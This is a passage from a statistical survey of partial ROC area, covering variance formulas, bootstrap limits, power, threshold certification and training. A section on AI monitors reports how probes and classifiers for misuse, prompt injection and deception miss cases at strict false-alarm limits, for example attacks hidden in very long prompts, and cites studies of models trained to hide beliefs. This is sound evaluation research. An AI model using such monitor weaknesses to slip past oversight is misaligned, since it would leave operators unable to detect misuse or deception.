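Here $V$ is the share of the hard negatives that a random positive outscores. $W$ is 0 for a negative outside the region. For a negative inside the region whose score corresponds to an FPR of $u$, $W$ is $(\text{TPR}(\beta)-\text{TPR}(u))/\beta$. For A with β = 0.01, the variances of $V$ and $W$ are 0.148 and 1.87, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.148/200+1.87/1000}=0.051$.

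| Measure for classifier A | Negatives in the region | Value | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full area | 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.010 | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| Partial area, β = 0.1 | 100 | 0.59 | 0.036 | 0.52 to 0.66 |
| Partial area, β = 0.01 | 10 | 0.26 | 0.051 | 0.16 to 0.36 |
| TPR at 10% FPR | 100 | 0.76 | 0.034 | 0.70 to 0.83 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 10 | 0.37 | 0.056 | 0.26 to 0.48 |

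These formulas assume large samples, so they are rough with ten negatives in the region. *Regression Analysis for the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (Cai and Dodd, 2008) develops the large-sample theory for partial areas and reports that it performs reasonably in small samples too. *Nonparametric Statistical Method for Partial Areas Under Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (He and Escobar) derives a direct variance formula for the area up to the first 50 false positives, an index that genomics researchers use. The region for that index always contains 50 negatives, but the corresponding β changes with the size of the database.

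More negatives help only up to a point. With 10,000 of them, the standard error of A's TPR at 1% FPR falls from 5.6 points to 3.7, but with 200 positives it can't fall below 3.4, however many negatives are added. Negatives are usually cheaper to collect, so a sensible plan is to add them until the positives account for most of the error.

### Bootstrap intervals

Most people use the bootstrap to get a confidence interval for a partial area. The evaluator resamples the positives and negatives in the test data separately, with replacement, and recalculates the partial area. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. To compare two detectors on the same cases, the evaluator calculates both partial areas on each resample and looks at the spread of the difference. MedCalc calculates its intervals for partial areas and for paired differences this way.

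Resampling becomes slow for the two-way partial area if each resample requires counting pairs. With 10,000 positives and 100,000 negatives, 2,000 resamples take up to two trillion comparisons. Chaibub Neto and colleagues developed a faster formula to avoid this, and their estimate also had considerably less bias than the pair count in small samples.

The bootstrap needs no assumption about the shape of the curve, but it can only reuse scores already in the test set, which is a problem at the far left of the curve. If a threshold produces no false alarms on 1,000 negatives, every resample also has none, so the bootstrap interval for the FPR runs from 0 to 0. An exact calculation shows that the true FPR could be as high as 0.3%, which is 3,000 false alarms a day for a system that screens a million negative cases daily.

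Something similar happens to the partial area with β = 0.001 and 1,000 negatives. The region then contains only the highest-scoring negative. About 63% of resamples include that negative, and they all have the same threshold. The bootstrap interval depends mostly on the gaps between the top two or three scores, and no resample can include a negative that scores higher than those in the original sample. With only a few negatives in the region, the interval gives little more than a lower limit on the uncertainty.

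Fitting a smooth curve avoids the shortage of data in the tail by using all the negatives to infer it, but the inference depends on the assumed shape being right. In Dodd and Pepe's simulations, such fits could be far off when the shape was wrong.

### Does a narrow region make it harder to compare two tests?

The usual objection to comparing two tests by their partial areas is that it wastes evidence. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* makes this objection, warning that such comparisons may lack statistical power, the chance of detecting a difference that really exists.

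Power depends on the size of the difference between tests as well as on the sampling error, and that difference can be larger in a narrow region. Ma, Bandos and Gur (2015), in *On the use of partial area under the ROC curve for comparison*, simulated comparisons of two tests on the same cases. The curves didn't cross, so one test was better throughout. They were binormal, bigamma (from gamma-distributed scores) or straight-line. When the curves were close to straight lines, comparing partial areas had more power than comparing full areas. When binormal curves were less flat, widening the range often increased the difference fast enough to add power.

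A test has a straight-line ROC curve if it scores some positives above every negative and the rest at random. The earlier example scored 30% of positives above every negative. The table compares it with a test that does this for 40%, and compares the binormal classifier A with a version that has $a=2.3$ instead of 2. The figures are the approximate chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level when each test is evaluated on its own 200 positives and 1,000 negatives.

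| Pair of tests | Full area | Partial area, β = 0.1 | Partial area, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line, 30% against 40% detected outright | 31% | 52% | 55% |
| Binormal, $a=2$ against $a=2.3$ | 55% | 56% | 26% |

For the straight-line pair, the partial area that depends on ten negatives per test has nearly twice the power of the full area. The positives that the tests can't detect are scattered at random among the negatives, which adds noise to the full area and halves the difference between the tests to 0.05, compared with 0.10 in the partial area. For the binormal pair, using β = 0.1 doesn't reduce the power, but using β = 0.01 halves it.

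That loss comes from a shortage of negatives, so it is easy to fix if negatives are inexpensive to collect. With 10,000 negatives per test, the binormal pair's power at β = 0.01 rises to 61%, compared with 62% for the full area. If confirming that each negative is healthy requires an expensive examination, a wider region such as β = 0.1 may be a better compromise.

*On use of partial area under the ROC curve for evaluation* (Ma, Bandos and colleagues, 2013) had already shown that the uncertainty of the standardised area, which is rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5, can either fall or rise as the range widens. The same two shapes explain this result. For classifier A, the standard error falls from 0.026 at β = 0.01 to 0.010 for the full area. For the test that detects 30% outright, it rises from 0.016 to 0.024. The paper also proves that, for curves of the common shapes, the standardised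 area itself increases with the range. A's is 0.63 at β = 0.01 and 0.79 at β = 0.1, so even rescaled areas aren't comparable across different ranges.

Accepting a loss of power is most justified when the curves may cross, because a comparison of full areas then has plenty of data but measures the wrong thing. Zhang (1998), in *A nonparametric method of comparing the partial areas*, constructed two crossing curves with the same full area whose partial areas differed significantly on both sides of the crossing. The curves of classifiers A and B also cross, and their full areas differ by less than 0.003. This is far less than the sampling error in the table above, so a test of full areas would almost never separate them. At 1% FPR, their TPRs differ by 30 points with a standard error of about 7, and 200 positives and 1,000 negatives are enough to tell them apart.

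If there is good reason to expect ROC curves of the same shape, as with two versions of one blood test that differ only in measurement noise, the full area is a fair substitute for the partial area and often has more power. The partial area and its confidence interval are still worth reporting, because a significant difference in full area doesn't show how large the difference is in the region where the test will be used.

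To plan a study, researchers need to guess the shape of the ROC curves. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* evaluates the standard Obuchowski–McClish and Hanley–McNeil methods and calculates the partial area from binormal parameters. A researcher who assumes the binormal pair at β = 0.01 would plan a much larger study than the straight-line pair needs.

### When the model is also trained on data

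All these intervals describe one fixed model, so they don't show how much the result would change if the developer retrained it on a different sample. Yousef (2013), in *Assessing classifiers in terms of the partial area under the ROC curve*, found that a classifier's true performance can vary a lot with the training set even when the estimated variance of its performance estimate is small. A narrow interval for one trained model is therefore weak evidence about the training method. The developer has to retrain several times to assess the method.

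A related worry is that a model may score well on its training data and poorly on new data. Learning theorists limit this gap with generalisation bounds, which hold for every model in a family at once and so also for whichever one training picks. Narasimhan and Agarwal proved one for the partial area between FPRs of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Taking the error to be one minus the partial area, they showed that with probability at least $1-\delta$

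$$\text{true error}\le\text{training error}+C\left(r(m)+\frac{r(n)}{\beta-\alpha}\right),\qquad r(k)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+d\ln k}{k}} .$$

Here $d$ measures how flexible the family of models is, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The term for the negatives grows as $1/(\beta-\alpha)$, which is about 150 for KDD Cup's range of 1.35% to 2.02%. For a region from 0 to 0.01, this factor is 100, so with 1,000 negatives the term for the negatives is at least $100/\sqrt{1000}\approx 3$ before the constant and the logarithms. The error can't be larger than 1, so the bound isn't useful at this sample size unless $C$ is small.

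Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Approximation Gap of Partial AUC Optimization*, obtained a much smaller term, of order

$$\frac1m+\frac{1}{\beta n},$$

ignoring logarithms. The product $\beta n$ is the number of negatives in the region, so this matches the intuition that only those negatives count. With standard tools, their analysis would give about $1/\sqrt m+1/(\beta\sqrt n)$, which is close to Narasimhan and Agarwal's. The improvement comes from a technique that considers only models with small errors, instead of the whole family.

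In exchange for the smaller term, the bound multiplies the training loss by $K/(K-1)$, where $K > 1$. With $K=11$, the true loss could be 10% above the training loss even with unlimited data. The bound also uses a squared loss, $(1-g)^2$ for a positive that outscores a negative by $g$, rather than the share of wrongly ordered pairs. A correctly ordered pair with a gap of 0.5 therefore still has a loss of 0.25. As a result, the bound is strongest for models that separate the training data almost perfectly.

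When β shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, keeping the negatives' term the same takes about 100 times as many negatives in Narasimhan and Agarwal's bound and about ten times as many in Jiang and colleagues'. For classifier A, which is fixed in advance, the formula for the sampling error gives about four times as many. The bounds are worst-case guarantees with unknown constants, so they are a poor guide to sample size. In both, however, a narrower region requires more negatives, while the term for the positives doesn't depend on β if only FPR is limited.

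### The fewest negatives that can certify a threshold

An operator with a hard limit on false alarms can't rely on the observed FPR alone. Setting the threshold at the tenth-highest score among 1,000 negatives gives an observed FPR of about 1%, but the true FPR will be above 1% nearly half the time, because the sample is about as likely to have too few high scores as too many.

A stricter method sets the threshold at the highest score among $n$ independent negatives and raises an alarm only for scores above it. Write $\alpha$ for the false-alarm budget, which in the rest of this section is what the letter means. The true FPR can exceed $\alpha$ only if none of the $n$ negatives came from the highest-scoring fraction $\alpha$ of the population. Each negative avoids that fraction with probability $1-\alpha$, so all of them do with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. For this to be at most $\delta$,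 the allowed chance of error,

$$n\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)} .$$

Both logarithms are negative, so the ratio is positive. For small budgets and $\delta=0.05$, it is about $3/\alpha$.

| False-alarm budget α | Negatives needed, δ = 0.05 | Negatives needed, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The argument uses only the ranks of the scores, so it works for any score distribution. With fewer negatives than the rule requires, even the highest observed score is too low to certify as a threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies the rule to monitors of AI agents and has the monitor abstain when there are too few negatives, as happened on a benchmark with only 23 independent negatives.

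The minimum is also an expensive place to stop. The highest of 299 negatives has an expected FPR of 1 in 300, a third of the 1% budget, and the unused two thirds cost detections. With more data, the developer can use a lower threshold, the $r$-th highest score, as long as the chance that fewer than $r$ of the $n$ negatives fall in the top fraction $\alpha$ is at most $\delta$. For a budget of 1% and $\delta=0.05$:

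| Independent negatives | Certified threshold | Expected FPR | TPR of A at that FPR | TPR of B at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | highest score | 0.33% | 24% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 5th highest | 0.50% | 28% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 84th highest | 0.84% | 35% | 66% |
| no limit | exactly 1% | 1% | 37% | 67% |

A loses more than B because its curve is steeper at the left edge.

The same rule works for a floor on recall if positives and negatives swap roles. Setting the threshold just below the lowest-scoring of 59 independent positives guarantees a miss rate of at most 5% at the same confidence level, and a 0.1% limit takes 2,995 positives. Bougaham and Frénay's model trained on the roughly 139 defective circuit boards used to set its threshold, so the rule doesn't apply to it. If the model had not trained on those boards, the rule would have given a miss rate of at most 2.1%. The miss rate on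 held-out boards was about twice that.

### Limits of the certificate

A threshold can be certified to meet an FPR limit and still be useless, because a threshold on random scores is as easy to certify as one on good scores. At an FPR of 1%, random scores catch only 1% of positives. Gao treats certification and detector quality as different questions, since extra negatives can make a threshold certifiable but can't make a detector separate the classes. An operator therefore also needs positives to measure the TPR, and the TPR interval from the start of this section still applies.

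The certificate also holds only while new negatives come from the same population as the calibration set. The small rise in harmless scores that doubled the FPR in the earlier example would invalidate it, no matter how many negatives the developer had used. Developers can address this by continuing to count false alarms in use and recalibrating when the count drifts.

It is easy to overestimate how many negatives are independent. If 300 negatives are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, they may provide little more information than 30 independent negatives, which can be enough to certify a budget of 10% but not 5%. Gao counts each task once, using its highest safe score. The scoring model must also be final before calibration. If a developer tries several models on the same negatives and keeps the one with the best certified threshold, the chance of error is no longer limited to 5%.

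The FPR budget is an average over all negatives. An FPR of 1% overall could be 0.5% for nine tenths of users and 5.5% for the rest. A developer who wants the limit to hold for each of five groups, with a 5% chance of any error, can allow a 1% chance of error for each group. That takes 459 independent negatives per group, or 2,295 in all, instead of the 299 needed for the overall limit.

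## How do monitors of AI systems fare at low false-alarm rates?

Some companies that offer language models to the public also run a monitor, a classifier that scores each conversation and raises an alarm if, for example, a user seems to want help with a cyberattack. The monitor can be a second language model, but this can nearly double the cost of the service if it is as capable as the one it monitors.

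An activation monitor, or probe, is much cheaper to run than a language-model monitor. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates in each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations, often from a single layer. The simplest kind scores each token by multiplying each number by a learned weight and adding up the results. It then averages the token scores or takes the highest. The language model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor, and Google now uses such probes in Gemini.

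### Why the alarms have to be rare

Almost all conversations are harmless, so even a small FPR affects many people. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's monitors for questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The monitors block the exchanges they flag. The earlier version flagged 0.38% of real traffic and the new one flags 0.05%. On a service with a million exchanges a day, this would reduce blocked exchanges from 3,800 to 500 a day.

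β can be much larger if an alarm only triggers another check. In one version of Anthropic's system, a small classifier passed about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one, because a false alarm at that stage costs only some computing time.

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimises 50 times the FPR on ordinary requests plus 5 times the miss rate. By the slope rule, this threshold falls where the ROC curve has a slope of 10, far to the left.

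False alarms also take up reviewers' time. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that 39% to 58% of the alarms from existing agent monitors were for safe runs. A higher threshold would not have helped much, because false and real alarms had similar scores. These figures come from benchmarks. False alarms would make up a larger share of alarms in ordinary use, where unsafe runs are probably much rarer.

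### Four tests with frozen thresholds

Gao, whose rule for certifying thresholds appeared in the previous section, tested whether monitors with good full areas are still useful when they have to keep to a false-alarm budget. There were four tests:

- In Models Under Pressure, the monitor picks out high-stakes inputs.
- In LASR, it predicts whether the language model Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before the model writes anything.
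- In AgentDojo, an agent built on the model Qwen2.5-7B reads a tool's output that contains an attacker's planted instruction. The monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out.
- In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent works in a web browser, and the monitor predicts before each action whether the task will fail.

Each test compared a monitor that uses only visible text, one that uses activations and one that combines the two. Gao set thresholds for false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%, at 95% confidence, on a separate set of negatives, then applied them unchanged to the test data.

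| Test (negatives used to set the thresholds) | Monitor | Full area | FPR and TPR, 5% budget | FPR and TPR, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure (69) | text | 0.940 | 0.3%, 38% | 5.0%, 67% |
| | combined | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| LASR (372) | text | 0.899 | 4.7%, 61% | 11.8%, 74% |
| | combined | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| AgentDojo (100) | text | 0.786 | 2.7%, 5% | 20.0%, 58% |
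| | activations | 0.803 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| ST-WebAgentBench (23) | activations | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

On Models Under Pressure, the combined monitor has a full area of 0.957 but finds only 64% of high-stakes inputs at the 5% false-alarm budget. With only 69 negatives for calibration, the certified threshold is the highest score among them, and its FPR on the test data is just 0.7%. The threshold for the 10% budget has a test FPR of 2.3% and a TPR of 74%. Because 2.3% is also below 5%, the monitor could catch at least about 74% within the 5% budget if it were calibrated on more negatives.

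LASR had 372 negatives, so calibration was less of an obstacle, but the combined monitor still caught only 72% of refusals at the 5% false-alarm budget. Gao thinks this is mainly because too many positives and negatives have similar scores.

The gap between how well monitors ranked attempts and how well they detected unsafe ones at a set threshold was largest on AgentDojo. The agent tried each case ten times. A case counts as a false alarm if the monitor flags any safe attempt and as a detection if it flags any unsafe one, so one case can count as both. One probe, which averages activations over the whole request, had a full ROC area of 0.922 when ranking single attempts. At its frozen threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, and at a 10% rate it caught four.

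Part of this contrast arises because the area of 0.922 compares individual attempts, whereas the threshold has to be above every safe attempt in nearly every case. When each case is scored by its highest attempt, Gao's main probe has a full area of 0.803, and it caught two of the 38. The sample is small, so even zero out of 38 is compatible with a true TPR of up to about 8%.

The 10% thresholds, by contrast, produced too many false alarms. The activation monitor raised them on 14 of 75 cases (18.7%) and the combined monitor on 15 (20%). If the test cases had come from the same population as the calibration cases, 14 or more false alarms would occur less than 0.2% of the time. The calibration and test sets used different user tasks, which probably differed in how often safe behaviour looks suspicious. False alarms were also uneven across applications. At the 5% budget, both of the text monitor's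 false alarms were in Slack, where its FPR was 14%.

On ST-WebAgentBench, the 23 negatives were too few to certify a threshold for either budget. The monitor's FPR was zero only because, without a threshold, it never raised an alarm.

Gao worked alone, and the samples are small. AgentDojo had 38 positive cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance. Both agent tests use one layer of one small model, and AgentDojo includes only one type of attack. Gao had already seen earlier results on the Models Under Pressure and LASR benchmarks. In LASR, 207 of the 969 test requests also appear in the training data, but the combined monitor did almost as well on the other 762, with a TPR of 71% at the 5% budget. These are four case studies, so they don't show how often monitors fail in general.

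### From steps to tasks

An agent may take dozens of steps in one task, and a single false alarm can interrupt the whole task. If each step has a false-alarm rate of $p$ and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If a monitor has a false-positive rate (FPR) of 5% per step and its false alarms are independent across steps, it will raise at least one false alarm on 23% of harmless five-step tasks, 40% of ten-step tasks and 64% of twenty-step tasks. Without independence, the rate for ten-step tasks could be as low as 5%, if the false alarms always fell on the same tasks, or as high as 50%, if no task had more than one. Even a very accurate estimate of the FPR per step therefore doesn't determine the FPR per task.

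To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% per task over ten independent steps, a monitor needs a rate of about 0.5% per step. If a developer ranks single steps and reports a partial area with β = 0.05, that area averages over a range of false-alarm rates ten times too wide.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, report false-alarm rates per run and per chunk, where a chunk is a part of a run such as one request or one action. Their working monitor, Iris, is a probe that looks for cyber misuse in the activations of Reflection AI's language model Beam. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless runs, Iris flagged 5.4% of harmless test runs and 0.8% of the chunks in them. The published counts imply about 13 chunks per harmless run, so if false alarms were independent across chunks, Iris would have flagged about 10% of the runs. The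 actual rate is lower because false alarms cluster in some runs and because runs vary in length.

Gao also recalculated the AgentDojo results with fewer attempts per case, setting a new threshold each time. At the 5% false-alarm budget, the text monitor caught 36% of unsafe cases (only five of 14) with one attempt per case and 5% with ten. When Gao instead varied which one of the ten attempts to use, the monitor caught anywhere from 5% to 94% of unsafe cases at the 10% budget. The number of attempts clearly matters, but there is too little data to measure its effect.

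Setting the threshold on the wrong unit can also inflate a published result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their deception probe had a TPR of at least 96% at 1% FPR. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, but the released code set the threshold at the top 1% of tokens pooled across responses. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the experiment with the threshold at the top 1% of harmless responses, and the TPR on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73%. Only the threshold had changed, so the original one must have flagged more than 1% of harmless responses.

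### When activations beat text

In Gao's first two tests, adding activations to the text monitor helped most at strict thresholds. On Models Under Pressure, it raised the full area by only 0.018 but raised the TPR at a 5% false-alarm budget by 26 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 43). On LASR, the TPR at that budget rose by 11 points (8 to 14). At a 10% budget, the gains fell to 8 points on Models Under Pressure, which could be chance, and 4 points on LASR. The full area therefore greatly understated the benefit at strict thresholds.

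On AgentDojo, activations didn't help. At the 5% budget, the combined monitor caught one case and the text monitor caught two. At 10%, they caught the same cases.

A probe's advantage depends on which text monitor it is compared with. The model calculates its activations from the text, so they can't contain information that the text lacks, and a good enough text monitor could match any probe. The text monitor on Models Under Pressure was a simple word classifier. The 26-point gain shows that activations add a lot to such a classifier, but a strong language model reading the text might have closed the gap.

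Alfano and colleagues compared Iris with three general-purpose language models that read the text. On long agent runs, the results were:

| Monitor | TPR (and FPR), threshold set for 1% | TPR (and FPR), threshold set for 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (probe) | 80% (1.0%) | 94% (5.4%) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 73% (1.3%) | 91% (5.3%) |
| Kimi K3 | 65% (1.2%) | 93% (5.9%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 40% (0.5%) | 86% (4.8%) |

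Iris and Kimi K3 are almost equal at about 5% FPR, but Iris is 15 points ahead at about 1%. Iris had an advantage in this test because the same labelling process produced its training data and the test labels, while the language models had only a written policy to follow.

On single requests from CyberSecEval, a public benchmark, Iris had the highest full area, 0.962, but all three text monitors had a larger partial area for FPRs up to 10%. Alfano and colleagues report partial areas on the standardised scale, which convert to an average TPR of 75% for Iris and 77% to 80% for the text monitors. These gaps are smaller than two standard errors, so the order is uncertain.

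The TPRs at the frozen thresholds could mislead. At the threshold set for a 1% FPR, Iris caught 68% of harmful requests and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash caught 53%, but Iris flagged 15 of the 750 harmless requests and DeepSeek flagged one. At the threshold set for a 5% FPR, DeepSeek caught 75% of harmful requests and flagged 17 harmless ones. DeepSeek is therefore 7 points ahead at an FPR of about 2%. Two TPRs are comparable only if the FPRs measured on the same test data are close, whatever FPR the developer intended.

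### How large is the gap?

A TPR of 60% or 70% at a low FPR is not unusual for a monitor with a full area above 0.95. If positives and negatives have normally distributed scores with equal spread, a full area of 0.95 corresponds to a TPR of 50% at 1% FPR, and a full area of 0.99 corresponds to 83%. The last column below gives the TPR of such a curve at the monitor's full area and FPR.

| Monitor and test | Full area | FPR | TPR | TPR of the equal-spread curve |
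|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, combined, Models Under Pressure | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 48% |
| Gao, combined, LASR | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 57% |
| Gao, activations, AgentDojo | 0.803 | 18.7% | 53% | 62% |
| Alfano and colleagues, Iris, CyberSecEval | 0.962 | 2.0% | 68% | 68% |
| Alfano and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, CyberSecEval | 0.953 | 0.1% | 53% | 26% |

Only the AgentDojo monitor did worse than the equal-spread curve, so most of these monitors are no weaker at low FPRs than their full areas imply. The gap between area and detection rate is expected, because an area of 0.95 does not mean a detection rate of 95%. Several of the FPRs are based on only a few false alarms, so the last column is a rough guide.

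Monitors with equal full areas can perform very differently at a particular threshold. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and tested lie detectors on them. Two probes had the same median full area, 0.75. With thresholds set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, their median balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and the specificity) was 0.52 for one and 0.65 for the other. This means the TPR was about 4 points above the FPR for the first probe and about 30 points above it for the second.

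A higher full area doesn't guarantee a higher TPR at 1% FPR either. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten positives and either an equal number of negatives or many more. On emails like those in training, the extra negatives raised the full area by 0.045 and the TPR at 1% FPR by 9 points. On text messages, which the probes had not trained on, they raised the full area by 0.012 but lowered the TPR at 1% FPR by 3 points. These differences are small and averaged over five probes, but a developer who chose by full area would have picked the worse method for use at 1% FPR on new data.

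Some studies of deception still report no result at a low FPR. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses the full ROC area as its main measure and leaves strict FPR limits to later work. That is reasonable for testing whether a model's activations separate lies from truthful answers at all, but that area doesn't show whether a lie detector would be usable.

### Which harmless cases count?

The FPR also depends on the harmless cases in the test set. With thresholds fixed at the 5% setting, Iris flagged 5.4% of harmless runs in its main test. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, but about 19% (standard error 9 points) of harmless runs from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacks on AI systems.

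Suppose one run in a thousand is harmful and Iris is used at its 1% false-alarm setting, where it catches 80% of harmful runs. If the harmless runs resemble those in the main test, Iris raises about 12 false alarms for each harmful run it catches. If they resemble the coding sessions, it raises about one.

Harmless cases that closely resemble attacks are the hardest test for a monitor. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes that look for instructions planted by an attacker. A standard probe flagged a median of 80% of clean twins, which are harmless conversations matched to the attacks. A probe trained on such matched conversations flagged 17%, and both probes caught nearly all plain-text attacks. In applications that neither probe had trained on, the standard probe flagged 57% of clean twins and the other flagged 22%. When both probes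 were set to flag 5% of clean twins, the matched training clearly improved detection for two models but slightly reduced it for two others.

The TPR can change as much as the FPR. Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on short prompts. One probe, which gives more weight to the tokens that seem most relevant, missed 10% of short attack prompts but 88% of attacks hidden in very long ones. Training it on long prompts as well reduced its misses on long prompts to 1%, at 22 times the training cost.

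## Why can a partial area not be trained like an ordinary loss?

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a slight change in each weight, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An ordinary loss is a sum with one term per training case, so a random mini-batch of cases gives the correct gradient on average. Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Foundations of Empirical X-risk Minimization*, calls this the unbiased stochastic gradient property, and the standard training methods for neural networks depend on it.

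The full area almost fits this pattern, because it is a sum over positive–negative pairs, and maximising it means minimising the number of wrongly ordered ones. The first obstacle is that a count has no useful gradient. If a positive scores 2 and a negative scores 3, the pair is one error. Raising the positive to 2.5 is progress, but the pair is still one error, so the gradient is zero. The usual remedy is a surrogate loss, a smooth or convex stand-in for the count. The pairwise hinge loss is a common choice:

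$$\max\big(0,\;1-(s(x^+)-s(x^-))\big).$$

The hinge loss for this pair is 2, and it falls to 1.5 when the positive's score rises to 2.5, so its gradient can now guide training. The hinge loss only approximates the area, however. It still penalises a correctly ranked pair whose gap is below 1, and it is 11 for a positive that scores 10 below a negative, though the area counts that as a single error.

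Mini-batches still work for this loss. Twenty random positives and 50 random negatives make 1,000 pairs, whose mean loss is, on average, the mean loss over all pairs. Kar, Narasimhan and Jain (2014), in *Online and Stochastic Gradient Methods for Non-decomposable Loss Functions*, point out that earlier methods for training on the full area with streaming data rely on this split into pairs. The partial area doesn't split into pairs this way.

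### A sum that changes its members

The partial area's sum covers only the $k=\lceil\beta n\rceil$ highest-scoring negatives, so its members can change whenever the model does.

Suppose β is 0.25, four negatives score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and a single positive scores 0.85. The region contains only the top negative, which outscores the positive, so the partial area is 0. One training step lowers that negative to 0.7, but the same weights score every case, and the step happens to raise the second negative from 0.8 to 0.88. The second negative is now the only one in the region, and it outscores the positive, so the partial area is still 0. The gradient did not include the second negative's rise because that negative wasn't in the sum when the gradient was computed. With the full area, its pair would have been in the sum, and its rise would have counted against the step.

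The gradient also jumps whenever two negatives swap places at the edge of the region, even if the loss for each pair is smooth. *Large-scale Optimization of Partial AUC in a Range of False Positive Rates* (Yao, Lin and Yang, 2022) lists this among the main obstacles, because many training methods have guarantees only for losses without such jumps. Theory for the partial area is still less developed than theory for the full area. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026) notes that partial areas add selection and sorting, and proves its results only for the full area.

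### Where the region starts

A convex loss has no local minimum above its lowest value, so training that keeps reducing the loss ends up at the minimum. For a linear scorer, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, the hinge loss for the full area is convex. Narasimhan and Agarwal proved that it stays convex when the area is restricted to false positive rates from 0 to β. They observed that the $k$ highest-scoring negatives are also the $k$ with the largest loss. The loss over the region is therefore the largest loss over any set of $k$ negatives, and the maximum of several convex functions is convex.

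That argument fails if the region starts above an FPR of 0, because the sum then skips the hardest negatives. In a small example, the scorer multiplies a single feature by a weight $w$. The positive has a feature value of 0 and the two negatives have 1 and −1, so the scores are 0, $w$ and $-w$.

| Weight $w$ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss, FPR from 0 to 0.5 (higher negative) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
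| Hinge loss, FPR from 0.5 to 1 (lower negative) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first loss has one minimum, at $w=0$. The second has a peak there and decreases on both sides, so training stays on whichever side it starts. The two sides are equally good here, but with real data one may lead to a much worse minimum.

Regions of this kind occur in practice. KDD Cup's range of 1.35% to 2.02% skips roughly the 1,370 highest-scoring harmless spots. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026), which trains models to represent images, leaves out the highest-scoring negatives because some may not be true negatives.

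Yao and colleagues write the loss for such a region as the sum over the top negatives up to β minus the sum over the negatives to be skipped. Their method needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^6$ steps to come within $\epsilon$ of a solution, while existing methods need $1/\epsilon^4$ on problems that are nearly convex. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the first bound by 64 and the second by 16. Both are worst-case bounds, and actual training may be much faster.

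Convexity matters most for linear models. A neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights even for the full area, and people train neural networks anyway. For these networks, a region that starts above a false positive rate of zero weakens the guarantees, but the training problem was already hard.

### What a mini-batch gets wrong

Finding the top negatives exactly requires scoring all of them, and doing so again after every training step because each step changes the scores. With a million negatives and 50 in each batch, ordinary training takes 20,000 steps to go through the negatives once. Exact selection would need a full pass of scoring for each of those steps. In *When AUC meets DRO*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2022) give this as the reason Narasimhan and Agarwal's method doesn't extend to deep learning.

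The obvious shortcut is to select within the mini-batch. With 50 negatives in a batch and β = 0.02, the method keeps only the highest-scoring one. But the top negative in a batch needn't be among the top 2% of all negatives. Each negative has a 98% chance of falling outside the top 2%, so the chance that all 50 do is

$$0.98^{50}=0.36 .$$

In 36% of batches, the shortcut trains on a negative from outside the region. The highest-ranked of 50 random negatives sits, on average, 1.96% (1/51) of the way down the full ranking, while negatives in the true region average 1%. The shortcut therefore behaves, on average, like a region nearly twice as wide as the one the developer chose.

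| Negatives in the batch | Negatives kept | Share of kept negatives outside the true top 2% | Average position of kept negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 36% | 1.96% |
| 500 | 10 | 12% | 1.10% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 4% | 1.01% |

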